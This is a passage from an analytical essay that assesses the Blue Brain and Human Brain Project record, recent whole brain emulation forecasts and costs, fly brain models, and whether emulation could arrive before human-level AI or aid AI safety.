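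The team called this "zero tweak", and they did leave the model's parameters alone, but they chose the test conditions. They ran these tests close to the transition between synchronized and unsynchronized firing, and by their own account the effects seen in living animals appeared only there.

Markram and colleagues acknowledged that the model had no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood vessels, neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust the activity of whole regions) or long-term plasticity, although Markram's 2006 plan had included rules for plasticity. Its synapses could strengthen or weaken briefly, but the circuit could not form lasting memories. The model also failed to reproduce the alternation between active and silent periods seen in living cortex, which the team thought might depend on input from other brain regions.

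### From a column to a mouse

Later models were much larger. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes experiments on a simulated 2.4 cubic millimeters of rat cortex with 211,712 neurons. The model lacked most of the synapses these neurons would have in a rat, because those synapses come from cells outside the modeled volume. The researchers compensated by injecting random fluctuations into every cell. They used a method from Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which sets the noise so that the tissue fires at low, irregular rates, as it would in a living animal. The noise carries none of the information that the rest of the brain would have sent.

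Blue Brain then moved to the mouse and generated wiring for the entire neocortex, though Neuroscience News described simulating the neocortex's activity as a future step. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that by the end the project had modeled 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses and produced an atlas of the cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, about a thousandth of the human number.

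The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automated reconstruction of mouse brains. The project used simplified models for the less-known areas and wrote that its tissue models "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain". It lists whole-mouse-brain simulation among the tasks its algorithms can perform, but mentions no behavior that such a simulation reproduced. Eleven years after Markram's date for a molecular-level rat brain, his team had a model of the smaller mouse brain, with less detail in many places than he had forecast.

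### Scoring the work against the roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their criteria for whole brains and left models of small volumes outside the hierarchy, though they considered such models useful milestones. The two projects would therefore score very low under a strict reading, but the scores below include partial credit for models of pieces of tissue and for models based on averages.

| Criterion | What the projects had by 2024 | Met? |
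|---|---|---|
| 1a, parts list | Cell shapes, firing types and densities, with many molecular parts missing | Partly |
| 1b, complete scan | No scan of any brain fine enough to show its synapses | No |
| 2, brain database | Large databases of typical tissue, with no one-to-one match to a real brain | Partly |
| 3, functional brain emulation | Some realistic activity in pieces of cortex | Partly |
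| 4, species-generic emulation | No simulated animal with the behavior and learning of its species | No |
| 5, individual emulation | No original to compare with | No |

The Human Brain Project's atlas includes BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution. The atlas is not close to meeting criterion 1b, because its maps come from sections 20 micrometers thick, too thick to trace the finest nerve fibers through. The roadmap's 2007 workshop called for slices of 50 nanometers, 400 times thinner.

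Partial credit on criterion 3 is slightly generous. The 2015 circuit had a synchronized and an unsynchronized state, which loosely resemble sleep and wakefulness, but it did not reproduce the alternation characteristic of slow-wave sleep.

Criterion 4 requires behavior. Flagship researchers connected brain models to robots, including a whiskered robot and a robotic hand that manipulated objects, and some of those models learned. They designed the models around particular abilities, such as recognizing a scene or navigating, rather than copying an animal's nervous system. Other teams, working from a fly's connectome, have since come closer to the roadmap's intended test.

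### The computers arrived on the slower schedule

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain at level 4 needs 10^18 FLOPS. With a budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million, the forecast date for that hardware moves 19.1 years earlier on the commodity trend, to about 2023, and 11.1 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, to about 2008. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first publicly ranked machine to reach 10^18 FLOPS in 2022, so the commodity forecast was right to within about a year. The supercomputer forecast was already wrong when the roadmap appeared, since the leading public supercomputer of 2008 was about a thousand times too slow.

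Markram's 2009 promise looks worse against the slower trend than against the faster one, because the slower trend put the hardware for a human brain model with compartments and ion channels 30 years after his date. One machine is a weak test, but Frontier still fell short of the roadmap's estimate for that level of detail by a factor of 10,000.

A shortage of computing power does not explain the state of the mouse model, however. The computer used for the 2005 column provided about 2 × 10^9 FLOPS per neuron. At that rate, 70 million neurons need about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOPS, roughly a sixth of Frontier's speed. Real programs seldom reach a machine's full speed, but a simulation that runs a hundred times slower than real time can still show whether the activity is right. A computer fast enough for a human brain at level 4 also existed by 2022, but nobody had a scan to load into it or a reliable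 way to work out the strength of each synapse from images.

### Critics and defenders

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac argued in *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021) that Blue Brain had no adequate way to tell whether its simulations were right. Most of its data came from slices of rodent brain at room temperature, and nothing tied the model to perception or behavior. Many of the model's parameters also depended on one another, so it was hard to tell which produced a given result. Different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can make a neuron fire in exactly the same way, so a match in firing doesn't establish that the mechanism is correct. Much simpler models had also produced similar waves of activity.

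Frégnac favored a test from the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice, modeled on Alan Turing's imitation game. An observer looks at recordings and tries to tell which come from tissue and which from the computer. Modelers add a mechanism only if a trained observer can detect the difference it makes. Koch and Buice suspected that much of Blue Brain's detail was irrelevant to its main predictions, partly because some crucial settings came from a simpler model of how synapses release their chemicals. If they are right, this is mildly encouraging for emulation, since a coarser model that needs less computing power might be enough. But those predictions covered a few seconds or minutes of activity in a circuit that couldn't learn, so details that were irrelevant to them might still matter for memory.

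Markram and colleagues had an answer to part of this. They checked the reconstruction at several stages against data they had not used to build it, and argued that large errors in cell shapes, densities or wiring would have shown up. They also said that disagreement with later experiments might reveal new biological principles or mistakes in the experiments. That is reasonable when someone does further experiments to find out which, as the team did with the cell counts. Without that step, disagreement counts as a discovery rather than as evidence against the model, and it is hard to say what result would count as a failure.

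The flagship is usually defended on the grounds that its goals and leadership changed, and it does seem unfair to fault the later Human Brain Project for failing to build something it had largely stopped trying to build. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, told the Helmholtz research association that the restructuring had "served the project well", and Pipa and colleagues concluded that the consortium had responded fully to the mediators. But Frégnac dates the turn toward computing infrastructure to the funding competition, before the protest, and attributes it to Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. The defense also doesn't apply to Blue Brain, which Markram led from beginning to end. He kept his method and his public funding, and the project ended with a model of an averaged mouse brain.

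The case for the tools is stronger. When the flagship ended, EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions, and the Commission granted another €38 million to develop it until 2026. Blue Brain published its software, about 18 million lines of code, and a nonprofit foundation now offers virtual laboratories based on its work. The Commission paid for both the flagship and the review that praises it, which is a reason to discount some of the praise, but researchers plainly use the tools. This is compatible with the critics' explanation, because a project can produce good databases and software without establishing that its simulated brain tissue works as a brain does.

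### What became of the claim on AI

The flagship's most direct contribution to AI was opening two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside researchers as services. Both computers use chips that imitate networks of firing neurons. Pipa and colleagues also credit the project with AI models for vision and robotics that react quickly and use little energy. Bostrom worried about this kind of by-product, though they describe no system with abilities anywhere near as broad as a person's.

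Markram, who dismissed existing AI in 2006, now chairs inait, a company he founded that sells AI based on what it calls digital brains. On March 18, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an agreement to develop and sell inait's products jointly. The partners planned to start with trading algorithms, risk management tools, financial advice and factory robots. In the announcement, Markram said, "After two decades of R&D we now have digital brain replicas", and claimed the know-how to teach these replicas to perform AI.

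The word "replicas" overstates what the models are, since Blue Brain's staff described them as averages. The announcement included no test results or sum of money. According to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft and Swiss start-up to commercialise AI digital brain tech*, inait describes its technology as a combination of convolutional, recurrent and graph neural networks with large language models. These are standard kinds of trained network, much like the learning systems Markram had considered a dead end. The brain models may add something, but measuring how much would require comparing inait's products with versions without them. Microsoft's interest suggests that it saw a possible market, but is only weak evidence that simulated cortex can do useful work.

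## 2025 and 2026: emulation forecasts now, and what Blue Brain's record adds to them

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025, ten months after Blue Brain ended, and is the fullest update of the 2008 roadmap so far. Its five authors estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They also found large gains in the underlying techniques. Neuroscientists can now record from about a million mouse neurons at once and have traced complete connectomes of adult fruit flies. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal, including the worm.

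### The missing data

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to hold emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a lack of data is the more fundamental limit. Electron microscope images show which neurons connect, but few of the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires. Modelers can estimate these parameters from recordings of activity, ideally in the same animal whose wiring they later scan, but such paired datasets are extremely rare. Biologists have had a worm connectome since 1986, but the best recordings still cover only about half of the worm's neurons. In people, recordings of this kind will probably stay "permanently out of reach", according to a passage of the report quoted in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

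The roadmap's warning about parameter estimation has therefore held up better than its expectation about computers. According to the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That computing requirement is a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for level 5, mainly because the new estimate is based on five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. Nobody has established that five are enough. About 20 graphics processors (GPUs) could run a simple model of a mouse brain, but the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the whole.

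Zanichelli and colleagues also rate models by where their wiring comes from. Blue Brain's method fits their category of "complex statistical rules", one step below the accurate connectome that they require of a minimal emulation. They describe detailed cortical circuits with inferred wiring as a proof of concept. But the website's minimal standard doesn't require plasticity, so a model could meet it without being able to learn. The fourth criterion in the 2008 roadmap was stricter and included the full range of learning typical of the species.

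### Current dates and costs

Maximilian Schons, who led the project, gave his own dates in a companion article, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The table below uses his figures.

| Brain | Neurons | Date | Cost | How far off he thinks he could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | In 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | No range given |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
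| Human | 86 billion | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls these dates optimistic, and for the mouse and human dates he assumes that researchers will have emulated a smaller brain first. With his error bars, the human date ranges from the late 2040s to nearly 2100. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals.

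His cost estimate for the human brain also depends on large savings that nobody has achieved. At current equipment prices, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his figure for the whole emulation. To bring a human connectome down to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent. Proofreading one rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. Automated tracing is improving quickly, and Schons reports that a Google program called PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, but even that reduction would leave the cost far above one cent per neuron.

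### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The closest result to an emulation so far is a fruit fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley built in 2024. It has more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, based on one fly's connectome. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, the team took the wiring from measurements and used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The team assumed that every neuron follows the same simple firing rule and stays silent without input. They left out direct electrical connections between cells and most effects of neuromodulators.

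The model used one value for the strength of a single synapse across the whole brain. The team chose that value so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz would make a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct.

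This is good evidence that wiring carries much of the information needed for some reflexes, and it is mildly encouraging for scale separation. The tests focused on feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well. The synapses were also fixed, so the model, unlike real flies, could not learn or remember.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. Its announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described behaviors "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. Virtual dust activates touch neurons from the antennae, activity spreads through the brain model, and a few output neurons trigger grooming, turning, walking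 or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual system was running but had little effect on behavior, and learning was "largely missing".

So the brain model influenced which action the fly took, but the realistic walking came from the trained controllers. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made this point by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. Her team used deep reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to teach the worm's brain to walk the fly, The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said a random network might do the same with Eon's simulated body. Shiu partly agreed and said the demonstration was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

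Brunton's result greatly weakens the walking video as evidence of emulation. It does not undermine the earlier feeding predictions, which didn't depend on a trained body and which Shiu's team checked in real flies. A useful next test would be to scramble the simulated fly's wiring, keep the controllers, and see whether it still grooms when dusty and eats when it finds sugar.

Newer anatomy suggests that Eon's interface also leaves out important circuits. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. In that map, distributed local circuits coordinate behavior, and Eon's controllers replace much of this circuitry.

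### Larger simulations with less data

Mouse models are much further from this kind of test. Schons describes only models of regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, and Blue Brain's much larger mouse model used generated wiring. Models with fixed synapses can reproduce a pattern of activity but cannot be used to test whether a simulated mouse would learn as a real one does.

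In the largest human brain simulation, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs in 2024. They simulated about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120 of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and limited each neuron to an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation was an impressive test of a supercomputer, but having as many neurons as a human brain is weak evidence that it processes information as a human brain does.

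A smaller project should be more informative about emulation. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during behavioral tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the larva's connectome in 2026. With it, modelers could test whether they can predict the brain's activity from its structure by comparing their predictions with the recordings.

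### Three conclusions from Markram's missed date

Markram's failure is not evidence that emulation is infeasible, because neither of his projects scanned a whole brain at the resolution that emulation requires or tried to copy one. The worm is a better argument for pessimism. Researchers have had its wiring for 40 years but still lack recordings of all its neurons, partly because a crawling worm bends and swings its head too fast for current tracking methods. This is evidence that emulation is hard, but not that it is impossible.

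Blue Brain's failure was partly a failure of statistical reconstruction, which filled in some connections differently each time it built a circuit. A scan instead provides the actual connections of one animal. Individual wiring matters even in tiny nervous systems. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. However, a scan-based project still has to solve three problems that Blue Brain did not.

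| Obstacle | Blue Brain | A project based on a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron parameters | Fitted them to samples, mostly from slices of tissue | Must infer them from structure or measure them separately |
| Plasticity | Left long-term changes out of the 2015 model | Gets only one moment from the scan and still needs the rules of change |
| Validation | Had no original brain to compare | Has an original, but must record its activity before the scan destroys it |

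A scan helps most with validation, at least in small animals. A researcher could run the roadmap's test for trained responses and also compare the emulation with recordings of the original animal's brain activity. Researchers can record only a small share of the neurons in a mammal's brain, so this advantage shrinks as brains get larger.

The evidence best supports giving little weight to project leaders' dates, although one missed forecast isn't enough to determine exactly how much to discount them. Markram needed to raise money, and his forecast depended on work that no one had done. Eon is in a similar position. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A US National Institutes of Health program aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to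 have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Unless Eon finds a much faster way to scan, it won't have a complete mouse connectome to emulate by its own date.

Schons is also a project leader, but he states his conditions and gives wide error bars, so his dates deserve more weight than Markram's or Eon's. Markram's record might provide a rough correction to them. He forecast ten years in 2009, and 17 have passed without success, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least 1.7. Extending Schons's 22 years, from 2026 to about 2048, by the same factor moves his date to about 2063. This is close to the 2064 median in Sandberg's 2014 model, but the agreement is partly luck and depends on using the smallest error Markram could have made.

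### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, draws mainly on the 2025 report and examines whether emulation could arrive in time to make advanced AI safer. It divides emulation into two largely independent problems. The first is scanning, which captures the state of a particular brain, like reading the trained weights of an artificial neural network. The second, which the memo calls functionalization, is learning the rules by which neurons respond and change.

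The memo treats scanning as expensive but feasible. About 16,000 microscopes might scan a human brain in a year for $4 billion, using an improved form of expansion microscopy, which swells tissue until ordinary microscopes can resolve its synapses. No existing system combines the required speed and resolution, so the $4 billion figure is much less certain than it sounds.

The cost of learning the rules is harder to estimate. djbinder thinks the responses of neurons over milliseconds and seconds are probably tractable, and that the critical uncertainty is how neurons change over hours and days. Drugs, hormones and sleep affect these slower changes through chemistry that current plasticity models leave out. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognizable at first and then drift, like a person under the influence of a drug. A million measurements of how neurons change might cost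 $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, and no one has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

This division also helps explain why Blue Brain contributed little to emulation. Markram's team worked mainly on the fast responses, which, according to the memo, are the easier part of functionalization.

### The price of one emulation

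The memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU that sold widely for AI work. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted most of the appendix behind this estimate, but the main steps are easy to follow:

1. Simulating five-compartment neurons and their synapses in 10,000 steps a second takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS.
2. Adding long-term plasticity doubles this to about 3 × 10^19 and raises the memory to 5 petabytes.
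3. Updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it reduces the computation by a factor of 10 to 50, since cortical neurons fire only a few times a second.
4. Storing numbers less precisely halves the remaining computation and reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes.

An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. The memo's central figure of 20,000 depends on deleting the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain model. But Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer GPU with 288 gigabytes, and about 12,000 of those would hold the full model. The estimate therefore seems reasonable to within a factor of a few, if five compartments per neuron are enough.

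At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs cost $40,000 an hour. djbinder expects an emulation to run at up to five times human speed, so work that takes a human an hour would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Hanson's economy of copied workers could not start at these prices.

But these are 2026 prices, and they matter less if emulation is decades away. If hardware costs halved every two years, a rate assumed here for illustration, the cost of running an emulation would fall to the professional's wage in about 11 to 15 years. Emulations would still have to compete with AI, which would benefit from the same cheaper hardware without having to reproduce a brain's biology.

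### Which comes first

djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, which means 2031 to 2036, or 2046 at the latest. Even the latest of these dates comes before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and that emulation would be generic and might not be able to learn. On these forecasts, the emulation-first scenario is very unlikely.

Someone who expects human-level AI only in the 2050s would see more overlap with emulation forecasts. But the two dates are linked, because emulation researchers already depend on AI to trace neurons. A slowdown in AI progress that delayed human-level AI for decades would probably delay emulation too. Fast AI progress might also bring emulation sooner, but mostly because human-level AI had already arrived. Emulation could still come first if governments stopped companies and researchers from developing general AI but allowed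 AI tools for neuroscience.

The memo also estimates how soon emulation could follow human-level AI. Learning the rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. These steps come largely in sequence and add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's main text gives about six months as the best case and more than a year as more realistic, but its summary suggests several years. Even a highly capable AI would find the delay hard to shorten, because laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature and tissue takes weeks to prepare.

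### Funding emulation for safety anyway

An international pause in AI development offers the most direct case for funding emulation now, because emulated researchers might arrive during the pause and help make later AI safe. djbinder puts a value on this. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and early funding saves Δ months. The funding matters only if the pause collapses within the months it saved, which has a probability of about

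hΔe^(−hT).

This peaks at Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the peak is about 0.9 percent, which the memo lowers to 0.3 percent to allow for less favorable cases. It then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful, a 10 percent chance of a pause if they are, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Spending $100 million would therefore reduce the risk by 0.0003 percentage points.

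The assumption that early funding saves only 0.3 months may be too pessimistic. The memo argues that advanced AI would quickly replace most earlier research, but the memo's timeline depends on experiments that AI cannot speed up. Collecting data from those experiments in advance might save months. If $100 million saved three months, the estimated benefit would be roughly ten times larger, though still small. But researchers might measure the wrong things, since nobody yet knows which molecules matter.

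The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a better reply, which does not require a finished emulation. In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he agrees that projects aimed at full emulation are probably harmful but argues for mapping whole-brain connectomes. He wants to understand the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as compassion, so that engineers could build similar motives into AI. These parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he estimates that researchers carefully characterize about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a connectome could show which groups to study first.

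Byrnes thinks whole-brain mapping would do little to speed up dangerous AI, because small studies of the cortex already reveal most of what a whole-brain map would show about the cortex's learning algorithm. The post's author is less confident that anyone can tell safe research from dangerous research in advance, and doubts that research can solve the hardest alignment problems while avoiding the core of intelligence. This is a serious objection to Byrnes's hopes for alignment but a weaker one to the mapping itself, and the author concedes that the post's main argument is not mainly about projects limited to connectomics.

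Byrnes's proposal also fits the AI forecasts better than emulation does. The memo acknowledges that insights about human motives could come long before a complete emulation. Schons thinks a full mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million, which would be near the start of the period djbinder considers most likely for human-level AI. Researchers would then have little time to find the relevant circuits, check that humans have similar ones and turn the results into something AI developers could use. A map limited to the regions that control innate drives could be ready sooner.
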